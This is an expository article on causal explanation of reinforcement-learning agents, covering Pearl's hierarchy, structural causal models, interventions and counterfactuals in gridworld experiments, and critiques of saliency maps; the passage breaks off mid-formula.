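# Causal explanation of reinforcement-learning agents: interventions, counterfactuals, necessity and sufficiency

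## Agents, environments and three kinds of causal question

Causal explanation of reinforcement-learning agents uses cause-and-effect models to work out why the agents act as they do, and why events turn out as they do when the agents act. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Its designers know its architecture and training data, but they can rarely predict its behaviour from them. Someone who wants to know why it did something can study it much as a scientist studies any system with hidden workings. They can watch it, change something and see what happens, or reason about how a past event would have gone if something had been different.

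In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) arranges causal questions in three layers: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He pairs these with seeing, doing and imagining. A small example shows most easily what the layers mean for an agent.

### A room with a key and a door

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) built a gridworld, a board of tiles on which an agent moves one tile north, south, east or west at each step. The board is a room with a key and a door. A reward lies behind the door, and picking it up ends the run. The door sometimes starts open and sometimes closed, and an agent can open a closed door only if it has collected the key. The starting positions of the agent and the key also vary at random.

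The agent is the system that acts, and its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment from start to finish, and its trajectory is the record of the states and actions in that run.

Déletang and colleagues trained two agents. Agent A practised on every starting arrangement, with the door open or closed, while Agent B practised only in rooms where the door was closed. Both agents collected the reward in nearly every episode with either door position. But B fetched the key every time, even when the door was open and the key was useless. A appeared to fetch it only when the door was closed, although in the measurements it also picked up the key in about half of the open-door rooms. Someone who saw only closed-door episodes would have a hard time telling A from B.

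The usual mathematical description of an environment like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the key room, the state must therefore include whether the agent is holding the key, as well as the positions of the agent and door. Otherwise, whether the door opens would also depend on earlier events, such as the agent picking up the key ten steps ago. Training pushes the agent towards a high total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

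### The room as a set of equations

An MDP's transition probabilities are enough for predicting what comes next, or for planning. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) points out that they are not enough to work out what would have happened in a finished trajectory if the agent had acted differently at some step. To answer that question, the paper rewrites the MDP as a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that determines each variable from its direct causes and a noise term.

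Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, use these equations:

- Next state: S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t))
- Action: A(t) = π(S(t))
- Reward: R(t) = g(S(t), A(t))

Here S is the state, A the action, R the reward and π the policy. The noise term U(t) is an unobserved variable that accounts for all the randomness in step t. Once U(t) has a value, f gives exactly one next state. A separate equation determines the starting state from its own noise term.

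To see what this adds, suppose the door has a stiff lock (the original room has no such lock) and the key turns only nine times in ten. The MDP then contains the entry "closed door, key in hand, try the lock: the door opens with probability 0.9". In the SCM, U(t) is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and f opens the door whenever U(t) is below 0.9. The two descriptions agree over many attempts, but in the SCM U(t) had a definite value on this particular attempt, perhaps 0.95, which is why the lock stuck. We can therefore keep that value and change something else. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite Buesing and colleagues to show that some choice of f and noise will always reproduce a given set of transition probabilities. Usually many different choices will, which causes problems later.

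Real agents often need more terms or equations. If the policy involves chance, it gets its own noise term. The agents in the key room also have an internal memory, so Déletang and colleagues write four equations instead of two: the world's state produces an observation, the observation updates the memory, the memory produces an action, and the action changes the world. One random seed supplies the chance in all four. This is close to a literal description of a computer program, since rerunning the program with the same seed produces the same episode.

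An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. To force the agent to move left at step 3, we replace only the equation A(3) = π(S(3)) with A(3) = left. The function f and the distribution of the noise stay the same. From step 4 the agent follows its policy again, although it may now be in a part of the room it would never have entered on its own.

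An analyst can edit other equations in the same way. Closing the door before the episode begins, for example, replaces part of the equation for the starting state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also counts replacing a whole policy π with another rule π′ as an intervention. Putting agent B in the room in place of agent A is an intervention of this kind.

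They also give an example in which the edit matters a great deal. An inventory manager looks at a storeroom each day and decides whether to restock it. Unrecorded operating errors affect both the manager's decision and the next day's stock. In the records, an empty storeroom that the manager leaves alone is full the next day 10 per cent of the time. If someone forces the decision "do not restock" on an empty storeroom, the figure is 82 per cent. The figures differ because the manager leaves an empty storeroom alone only on days without an error, while the forced decision applies regardless of errors, and most days in this model have an error. So a table of transition probabilities is ambiguous until we know whether it came from observing actions or forcing them. (The two tables coincide when the action depends only on the recorded state and the randomness in the action is independent of the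 randomness in the transition.) Each table covers only one layer of Pearl's hierarchy, whereas we can use the SCM to answer questions in all three.

### One question from each layer

For questions about whole episodes, Déletang and colleagues reduce the room to three variables: D, whether the door starts open or closed; K, whether the agent picks up the key; and R, whether it gets the reward. We can calculate exact answers by hand in an idealised version where the door starts closed half the time and the lock always works. Agent A takes the key exactly when the door is closed, and agent B always takes it. Then R = 1 if the door was open or the agent took the key, and R = 0 otherwise.

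**Association.** How likely is the reward, given that the agent took the key, or P(R = 1 | K = yes)? To estimate this, an observer collects episodes, keeps those in which the agent took the key, and calculates the fraction that earned the reward. For agent A the probability is 1, but it is also 1 when A left the key alone, because A leaves it only when the door is open. Taking the key therefore appears unrelated to the reward in these records.

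**Intervention.** If we make the agent take the key, the probability of reward, P(R = 1 | do(K = yes)), is again 1. If we keep the agent from taking the key, the probability drops to one half, since half the doors are closed and will now stay closed. The key therefore affects the reward. It looked irrelevant before because the door influences both whether the agent takes the key and whether the agent needs it.

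K summarizes a series of moves, so do(K = yes) does not fully specify what an experimenter should do. The experimenter could steer the agent to the key or edit the starting state so that the agent already holds it. If steps reduce the agent's reward, these two interventions may have different results.

The **counterfactual** question is whether an agent that took the key and got the reward would have got the reward without the key. The probability that it would have is written P(R_{K=no} = 1 | K = yes, R = 1), where the subscript marks the imagined change and the part after the bar records what really happened. For agent A the answer is no, because A takes the key only when the door is closed, and without the key the door would have stayed closed. For agent B the answer depends on whether the observer knows the state of the door. If the observer knows it, the answer is yes for an open door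 and no for a closed one. Otherwise the probability is one half, because B always takes the key, so its doing so gives no information about the door.

The counterfactual gives different answers for A and B, even though do(K = no) gives one half for both. The intervention deletes the equation for K, the only equation in which the two agents differ. The counterfactual deletes that equation too, but only after using it as evidence about the door. Later sections use such counterfactual answers to measure how necessary an action was.

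Pearl holds that information from a higher layer is enough to answer questions in the layers below it, but not in those above it. We cannot tell from observational data alone what an intervention would do. Even a controlled experiment cannot show what would have happened to a particular subject under a different treatment, because we cannot go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already received it.

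If an analyst has a simulator for an artificial agent and controls the seed, they can restart an episode and change one thing. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, likewise study systems in which an experimenter can carry out certain counterfactual actions directly, by feeding different versions of an input to different mechanisms on the same unit. They stress that this requires specific capabilities, and that a counterfactual can be well defined without being open to experiment. An analyst can't restart an episode when the agent is a robot in a real warehouse, or when all they have is a single log from a company that will not share its system.

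### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Even unlimited experimental data would almost never settle every counterfactual question. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost any SCM, even knowing all the exact probabilities at one layer leaves questions in the layers above it open. "Almost any" means that if you drew an SCM at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs, the probability of drawing one in which a lower layer determines a higher one would be zero.

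The proof shows that for nearly every SCM, there is another that gives the same answers in the lower layer but different answers above it. One example uses two coins, the first of which determines whether a patient is treated. In one model, the treatment has no effect, and patients recover if the second coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. In the other, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients recover on tails. In both models, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, so no trial of any size can tell the models apart. If a treated patient died, the second coin must have landed tails. Without treatment, that patient would still have died in the first model but would have recovered in the second.

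The same thing can happen in the room. Suppose the stiff lock still opens with the key nine times in ten, a hard shove opens a closed door without the key two times in ten, and the agent gets one attempt per episode. Experiments can measure both rates to any precision, but they cannot show how often the episodes in which a shove would work are also ones in which the key would work. If an agent used the key and got through, the probability that a shove would also have worked is between one ninth and two ninths, depending on that overlap. If both rates were one half, as in the patient example, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

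Experiments do fix every counterfactual in some cases. If X is a coin flip and Y copies X, they do so because no chance remains between the cause and the effect. The idealised room, where the lock always works and the observer records the door, is an exception for the same reason. But it is hard to know that a given case is an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the theorem about what statistics can verify. It shows that no amount of statistical data could confirm any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones. This remains true when the time order of the variables is known, as it is in an episode. The paper also shows that the failure extends to the quantities that measure whether a cause was necessary or sufficient. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, even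 for simple models with yes-or-no variables, the number of extra bits needed to specify the higher-layer answers can grow with the square of the model's size.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem to mean that causal inference is hopeless. Much of the field consists of finding assumptions that let us move up a layer, such as a diagram of which variables enter which equations. The theorem also concerns what data can determine. If we have the mechanisms themselves, as we do when the environment is a program we can read and run, we can compute the answers in all three layers. But someone who offers a counterfactual explanation of an agent from logs alone, or from experiments alone, has nearly always assumed something that the data did not supply, and it is reasonable to ask what they assumed.

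### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

"Why?" is ambiguous when we ask it about an agent. We may want to know why the agent took a key, in which case the action is the effect and we look for its causes in what the agent observed or remembered. Or we may want to know why a reward followed, in which case the action is a candidate cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from earlier research, which used counterfactuals to explain an agent's choice of actions. They instead look for a few changed actions that would have led to a better outcome. Lally and colleagues also explain outcomes, and they look for the causes of a bad outcome among the agent's actions because the agent controls the outcome through them.

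In the three-variable room, the link from D to K helps explain the action, and the link from K to R helps explain the outcome. Questions about actions and questions about outcomes both come up in every layer.

| Layer | Why did the agent take the key? | Why did the reward follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often does the agent take the key when the door is closed? | How often does the reward follow when the agent has taken the key? |
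| Intervention | If we close the door, will the agent take the key? | If we make the agent take the key, will the reward follow? |
| Counterfactual | The door was closed and the agent took the key. Would it have done so with the door open? | The agent took the key and got the reward. Would it have got the reward without the key? |

Agent B shows why we should not mix up the columns. In a room with a closed door, B fetches the key, opens the door and collects the reward. B got the reward because it had the key, but it did not fetch the key because the door was closed, since it would have fetched it anyway. For agent A in the idealised room, both explanations are true. The two agents can produce the same trajectory, and the explanation of the outcome is the same for both, but the explanation of the action is different.

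Another natural answer to why B fetches the key is that B trained only on closed doors. This is a legitimate causal claim about where the policy came from, but π is given in the equations above, so they cannot support it. Testing it would require a larger model in which the training rooms are a variable that affects the policy, and the agent would have to be retrained on different rooms.

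## Why watching an agent does not show what drives it

In the key room, an observer who watches long enough can tell the two agents apart, because some doors start open and agent B then fetches a key it does not need. Déletang and colleagues also built a maze where watching longer does not help, because two agents choose for quite different reasons but behave alike in every ordinary episode.

The maze is a T-shaped corridor with a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. The episode finishes when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is either grass or sand. In the ordinary mazes, the pill is always on the left when the floor is sand and on the right when it is grass. The two agents, again called A and B, are new. Agent A trained only on these two arrangements. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position, so it had nothing to gain from looking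 at the floor.

Both agents go to the pill almost every time. But an agent that looks for the pill and an agent that looks at the floor would take the same turn in each of these mazes, so we could not tell which kind we are watching even after another thousand episodes.

### Moving the pill

The experimenters picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random, then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other arm. They let the agent run and recorded which end it reached. In a second test they changed the floor instead. These are the probabilities they estimated from 1,000 runs:

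| What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the experimenter puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the experimenter puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the experimenter lays the "left" floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
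| Goes right when the experimenter lays the "right" floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A had been following the floor. Once the floor no longer indicated where the pill was, A found the pill about half the time (0.536), while B found it as reliably as before (0.996). (The paper's text pairs sand with left, but its results pair grass with left, so one of them has the labels swapped, which doesn't affect the argument.) The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the gap is far too wide to be due to sampling error.

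We can write down exactly where watching and intervening part ways. Let T be the end the agent chooses, R the side where the reward pill lies, and F the floor. Someone who only watches gets

- P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

and someone who places the pill gets

- P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

The second equation is the adjustment formula. Both equations average the agent's behaviour over the two floors, and only the weights differ. Suppose an agent always follows the floor. When the pill is on the left, it goes left with probability 1 on sand and 0 on grass. In the ordinary mazes a pill on the left always comes with sand, so the weights are 1 and 0, and the observer gets a probability of 1. When the experimenter places the pill on the left, the floor is still sand only half the time, so both weights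 are one half and the probability is one half, close to A's 0.536. An agent that follows the pill goes left on either floor, so the weights make no difference, and B's two figures agree.

The formula includes the floor because the pill has two possible links to the agent's choice. One is direct, if the agent looks at the pill. The other is a back route from the pill to the rule that generates the mazes, then through the floor to the agent. The rule is a confounder, a common cause that makes the pill and the choice vary together even if neither affects the other. Holding the floor fixed blocks the back route, and the formula weights each floor by its ordinary frequency P(F = f) because moving a pill by hand does not change the floor. The formula works with any set of variables that the supposed cause does not affect and that blocks every such back route. It does not require measuring the confounder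 here, because the confounder reaches the agent only through the floor.

An observer cannot use the formula to avoid the experiment, because it contains P(T = left | F = grass, R = left), and no ordinary maze has a grass floor and a pill on the left. Someone would have to build such mazes to estimate that term. If one maze in twenty broke the usual pairing of floor and pill, the observer could estimate it from those mazes instead. An agent that always follows the floor would then go left in 95 per cent of the mazes with a pill on the left, and the formula would correct this to 50 per cent.

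The key room has the same gap, with the door as the confounder. In the idealised version, agent A never leaves the key behind when the door is closed, so its records don't include that case. We could fill the gap only because we know how the door works.

The analyst also has to think of the floor as a possible cause. Moving the pill shows that A does not follow the pill, but not what A follows instead, so the experimenters needed a second hypothesis and a second test. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the floor was easy to spot in this maze and that analysts cannot generally expect the cause to be so obvious.

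### Which agent leads

In the maze, the pill is in place before the agent moves, so the agent's choice cannot have put it there. Déletang and colleagues ran another experiment in which the order of events gives no such clue. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same moment. One of them, the leader, picks a direction at random. The other tries to match it within the same time step, but acts at random 10 per cent of the time.

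An analyst can write the joint probability of the two agents' steps as P(blue) × P(red | blue), which matches a model in which blue leads, or as P(red) × P(blue | red), which matches one in which red leads. The two products are always equal, so no record of the agents' steps can be evidence for one model over the other. The experimenters initially gave each model a probability of 0.5, and it was still 0.500 whether they saw the agents step the same way or apart.

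Then they pushed the red agent to the left. If blue leads, it ignores the push and steps left half the time. If red leads, blue should copy it, and the reported results imply that the imitator succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. So if blue also steps left, the probability that blue leads falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89), or about 0.36. If blue steps right, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11), or about 0.82. (The paper's exact figures are 0.361 and 0.823.)

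A step to the right is stronger evidence than a step that matches the push, because an imitator rarely makes that mistake, whereas a leader matches the push half the time by chance. One push helps distinguish the models but is not conclusive, and repeated pushes provide more evidence. If blue followed five in a row, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 5 per cent.

### Saliency maps

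When an agent plays from a screen, an analyst can also try to find which parts of the image it responds to and highlight them in a heatmap called a saliency map. One method computes the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would change the outputs. Another blurs a small patch, measures how much the agent's policy shifts, and repeats this across the image. Analysts can also paint over a whole object with the background colour, or build the network with an attention layer that produces a map as it runs.

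The blurring and painting methods intervene on the pixels, so they go beyond observation. But people who read the maps usually want to know how the ball or the enemy affects the agent, and blurring the ball doesn't show what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else. The blurred image may also be one the game could never produce, and training did not determine how the network should respond to such an image.

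Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how researchers were using saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

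Atrey and colleagues restated claims based on saliency in a form that an experiment could refute: this object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a particular thing, and so it behaves in a particular way. They then tested three claims with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game's state. The game itself draws the new picture, so the picture stays consistent with the game's rules.

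The first claim was that agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. Agents often open a tunnel, and the saliency map lights up around it, which suggests such aiming. To test this, the experimenters slid the whole wall sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it was weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right, and mirroring the wall, ball and paddle together did not preserve it either. This is good evidence that the brightness depends on location, but weaker evidence about the aiming, because the experimenters measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

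The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The experimenters reset the displayed score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agents' rewards fell by different amounts, often because the agent died early, so the display affected how they played. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one of these correlations was statistically significant. Someone reading the saliency map would have known that the score mattered, but not how it affected play or which changes would lower rewards the most.

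The last claim, that Amidar agents watch for nearby enemies, was based on observers' mistaken impression that enemies became more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had little correlation, and when the experimenters moved the enemies closer or farther away, the effect on saliency was close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one, which seems fair. In the grass-and-sand maze, a map might well have highlighted the floor and saved the analyst some guessing, but someone would still have had to change the floor to find out whether it drove the agent's behavior.

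### Attribution since 2025

Newer work does little to weaken that conclusion. The clearest case is Pong, where the computer's paddle automatically follows the ball up and down. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reaches the maximum score and whose explanation map looks reassuring. When the opponent's paddle is hidden, the agent moves the wrong way and misses the ball, because it had been using the opponent's position to estimate the ball's. The ball has the same role here as the maze generator, since it determines both where the opponent's paddle is and where the agent should move.

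Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, note that maps for such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which leads viewers to think the agent takes in everything relevant. They argue that only altering the game can expose the shortcut. Agents do worse without the opponent, but also when the opponent stays visible and merely stops moving as the ball flies away from it. The second change keeps every object on the screen, which suggests that agents don't fail only because the screen looks strange without the opponent.

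The same team tested agents on 15 Atari games after making one change to each, usually one that made the game easier. People improved on 13 of them. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance on 10. Added difficulty is unlikely to explain such a drop when people find the changed game easier, but the drop does not show which shortcut the agent took.

Other researchers have tried to improve the maps or to test them without changing the game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SARFA, which scores regions by how specific and how relevant they are. It also describes a sanity check in which researchers alter the network's learned parameters and see whether its maps change. A map that stays the same cannot be about what the network learned. One method, Noise Sensitivity, showed little dependence on the parameters. However,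 a map can pass this check and still mislead people about the game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes measuring how the maps change over the course of training, which makes their use more systematic.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that saliency methods come from image classification and produce maps without using information about the rewards an agent received or the states it moved through.

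The deeper problem is that nobody knows the right answer to check an attribution map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, write that an attribution can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They note that one well-known method for Atari agents has been verified only on a feature its inventors planted, and that the inventors of another compared its maps with human eye movements, which are evidence about people rather than agents. Their remedy is a complete copy of the Atari 2600 console that matches a reference emulator exactly on 64 games and also supplies gradients. Researchers could run attribution methods on it and compare the results with a mechanism they know exactly. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. The known mechanism is also the console's, not the agent's, so doing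 well on this test would make a method more credible without confirming any particular map of a trained agent.

### When observed probabilities are enough

If correlations are this treacherous, it is odd that reinforcement learning works at all. Agents learn largely from which rewards followed which actions, and they often learn to act very well. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain why. Let A be the action, Y any later outcome, and O the variables the learner observes. If O includes every direct cause of A, then

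- P(Y | O = o, do(A = a)) = P(Y | O = o, A = a)

for every action that has some chance of occurring when O = o. The reason is short. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, and forcing the action deletes one factor, the probability of the action given its direct causes. Once we hold those causes fixed, the deleted factor is a constant and cancels out.

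An agent that learns from its own actions meets this condition, because its data include whatever its policy took as input. Random exploration is not a problem, because the random draw affects the reward only through the action. A learner that studies someone else's actions meets the condition if it sees everything the actor's choices depended on. For example, a program that learns from records of Go games meets it because it sees the whole board. But even an agent learning from its own play needs a causal model to answer questions that take the outcome as evidence, such as "I failed to score, so what if I had taken a shot?"

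Schulte and Poupart use the example of an athlete and a coach to show how an outsider goes wrong. The athlete shoots if and only if he or she is healthy and close to the goal. A shot goes in if the athlete is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unwell. The athlete and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. The coach can see where the athlete stands, but not whether the athlete is healthy.

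The athlete chooses to shoot from close range only when healthy, and the coach sees half of these shots go in. If the coach orders a shot from close range, the athlete is healthy only half the time, so the chance of scoring drops to one quarter. For an athlete who knows they are healthy, the chance is one half whether the shot is chosen or ordered. The coach's statistics are accurate, but they cover only shots the athlete chose to take.

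Learners can do better if they allow for information they cannot see. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on 12 Atari games in which the learner trained on the play of a demonstrator that saw more than the learner did. A method designed for hidden confounders clearly beat the methods that ignored them and on average scored slightly above the demonstrator.

An analyst who studies a trained agent from outside usually cannot see everything that causes its actions. An agent in a maze, for example, may have an internal memory that directly affects its actions but does not appear in a log of its positions and moves. If the agent acts on a cue that is missing from the log, and that cue also indicates where the reward is, the cue confounds the relationship between action and reward for anyone who has only the log.

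A complete log may not help either. A learner that explores will try different actions in the same state, but a finished policy may always choose the same one, which leaves no frequencies for the alternatives. The equation above also describes only what actions do. To find out whether the pill drove the agent's choice, the analyst would have to apply the same rule to the pill and hold its direct cause, the maze generator's choice, fixed. Once that choice is fixed, the pill never varies in the ordinary mazes.

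Even an agent's own experience can mislead it about which features of its surroundings matter. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. They trained agents in a maze that shows a green or purple signal at the start and rewards them for reaching the goal of the same colour. A practised agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so it can forget the signal and go by its location. The agents created this correlation between location and signal by always taking the same two paths, and their performance dropped when the researchers added ice that made them slip from one path to the other.

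*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives an example with a key and a door at opposite ends of a corridor. The agent starts near the key, picks it up and walks to the door. On this route, the agent always has the key and earns the reward when it reaches the door. If someone places the agent at the door instead, it may not have the key, so the expected reward there is different. This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart, whose equation holds fixed everything the policy depends on, including the key if the policy uses it, but a problem arises when the agent learns to ignore the key.

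In Suau's experiments, agents were less prone to such habits when they trained on how much better an action was than the average for its situation, rather than on its total expected reward, because the first method gives rare situations more weight. But an analyst cannot tell which agents have the habit by watching them on the usual route. An agent with the habit fetches the key, carries it down the corridor and opens the door, just like an agent that checks whether it has the key.

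## Changing the environment or the action and measuring the effect

An analyst can test whether an agent is just following its usual route by separating two things that normally occur together and comparing the result with what each rival explanation predicts. Déletang and colleagues describe a procedure for such experiments. One of their examples is an agent that may be relying on its location.

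### One experiment, step by step

Their maze is a wide corridor with a turn to the left or right at the end. A tile at the start is the cue: grass means the reward is at the left end, and sand means it is at the right. The agent sees only the tiles around it, so the cue is out of sight by the time it has to turn. One agent has a memory layer in its network, but the other has none, so the cue can affect that agent's later choices only through its position. Both agents still reach the reward nearly every time.

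The analyst starts by choosing a few variables that summarize an episode. In this example, they are the cue, which side of the corridor the agent is on partway along, and which end it reaches. The variables should be logically independent, so that the analyst can set one without contradicting another, so "walks on the left" and "walks on the right" would not work as two separate variables.

The next step is to state rival hypotheses as causal models. If the agent remembers the cue, the cue has a direct effect on the final turn. But both agents move to the reward's side of the corridor early, so an agent could forget the cue and turn towards the nearest wall. In that case, the cue affects the turn only through the agent's position.

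Then the analyst sets a variable whose effect the hypotheses disagree about. The experimenters let the agent see the cue and walk most of the way, then pushed it to the opposite wall. An agent that remembers the cue should go back, while one that relies on the wall should continue to the wrong end. Ordinary episodes almost never include an agent on the "wrong" side, so the analyst has to create these cases and estimate their probabilities separately.

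Finally, the analyst runs many episodes and compares the results. Déletang and colleagues used 1,000 for each case. They started from a flat prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely before seeing any data. With two possible results, k successes in n episodes then give an estimate of (k + 1) / (n + 2), so 250 successes in 250 episodes give 0.996, and no estimate reaches 1.

| What the agent does | With memory | Without memory |
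|---|---|---|
| Goes left after grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Goes right after sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Goes left after grass, despite a push to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Goes right after sand, despite a push to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The push made no difference to the agent with memory. The agent without memory went to the wrong end in roughly nine out of ten episodes after grass and nearly always after sand, as we would expect if it were following the wall. If the push had only confused it, it would still have found the reward about half the time. The experimenters knew which agent had no memory, so this was also a check that the procedure gives the right answer.

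### Where to intervene

An analyst can intervene at several points in the loop between agent and environment, and the choice determines which question the experiment answers.

Intervening on the environment changes what the agent sees, but may also change other things. For example, moving a reward pill changes both the image the agent sees and the place where it can collect the reward. If the analyst edits only the image, the agent may walk to the pill it sees and find nothing there. Both experiments can show whether the sight of the pill guides the agent, but they will give different results for how often it gets the reward.

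Forcing an action, by contrast, shows what the action leads to, but not why the agent would have chosen it, because the agent no longer chooses. The push in the corridor, however, changes the agent's position, which is part of the environment's state, and leaves the agent free to choose its next action, so we can learn something about the agent from it.

The third option is to change the agent's internal state. An analyst could copy the memory of an agent that saw sand into one that saw grass, then watch which way the second agent turns. Déletang and colleagues mention such interventions but don't carry any out. One would have been useful in the corridor. The push showed that the agent with memory does not follow the wall when the wall and its memory disagree, but we don't know whether it would follow the wall if its memory were blank.

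Changing the environment can also show where a policy stops working. In another of their experiments, an agent trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room collected 96.5 per cent of them in similar tests. When the experimenters moved the reward, its success rate was 98.6 per cent in the south, 71.1 per cent in the west, 50.7 per cent in the east and 23.0 per cent in the north. Testing each part separately matters because the average, about 61 per cent, would not show how badly the agent does in the north.

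### The key and the door

The earlier calculations for the key room assumed perfect agents and a perfect lock. These are the probabilities that Déletang and colleagues measured:

| What happens | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, when the agent happens to take the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Reward, when the agent happens to leave the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Reward, when the experimenter makes it take the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
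| Reward, when the experimenter keeps it from the key | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Takes the key, when the experimenter closes the door | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Takes the key, when the experimenter opens the door | 0.513 | 0.996 |

The interventions show that the key raises agent A's chance of reward by 0.482, although it looks useless in A's ordinary episodes, as in the idealised room. This effect comes mostly from how the room works. The last two rows describe the agents themselves. A responds to whether the door is closed or open, with a difference of 0.485, while B takes the key either way.

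B's 0.445 is based on very little data, because B leaves the key behind in only about three episodes out of 1,000, and the flat prior pulls the estimate towards one half. B's 0.334 is lower than we would expect, given that about half the doors are open. The paper does not explain why. The number of episodes may have been small, or B may behave oddly when it can't get the key, having always fetched one in training.

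### The effect along one path

Déletang and colleagues also wanted to measure how much the door affects the reward by way of the key. They chained the two effects together:

- f(D = d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d))

D is the door, K is whether the agent takes the key, and R is the reward. The first factor is how often taking or leaving the key leads to the reward, and the second is how often the agent makes each choice for a given door.

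For agent A and an open door, this gives 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487, or 0.744. For a closed door it gives 0.978. The difference, 0.234, is the effect along the path from door to key to reward. For B the difference is only 0.001. Because K has two values, the difference equals the product of the two effects in the table, which for A is 0.482 × 0.485.

But agent A gets the reward in 99.5 per cent of episodes with an open door, not 74.4 per cent. The formula's prediction is wrong because its first factor, 0.497, averages over rooms with open and closed doors. When A leaves the key, it almost always gets the reward if the door is open, but it is stuck if the door is closed.

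The formula's result, 0.744, is the chance of reward in an experiment where an experimenter shows the agent an open door, lets it decide about the key, and then replaces the door with one that is open or closed at random. It would also be the chance of reward in an ordinary room with an open door if the door affected the reward only through the key, but in this room an open door also lets the agent straight through.

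The published difference of 0.234 is still a legitimate path effect, but it is roughly the average of two very different cases. The effect is zero when the door is really open, because the key then makes no difference, and about 0.48 when the door is really closed and the key makes nearly all the difference. Since the average describes neither case, it would be clearer to report the two effects separately.

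Another assumption is that nothing else influences both whether the agent takes the key and whether the key matters. For example, some rooms might have a second way in, and an agent might respond to a closed door by fetching the key only in those rooms. On average, the door would affect the key and the key would affect the reward, but the path from door to key to reward would have no effect, because the agent would fetch the key only where it didn't need one. In the actual experiment, the starting positions of the agent and key could have a similar influence. They probably matter little, since both agents get the reward almost every time.

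The finding that A responds to the door and B doesn't still holds, because it comes directly from the measured key-taking rates. The path effect also helps explain why A's rewards look almost unrelated to the door. Closing the door lowers A's success rate only from 0.995 to 0.960, because A usually compensates by fetching the key.

### Scoring every variable

In these experiments the analyst had to suspect a particular cause before testing it. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead scored every variable in the agent's state by how much it mattered to an action. If the agent took action a, the score for variable i is

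- w_i = |A_i − a| / δ

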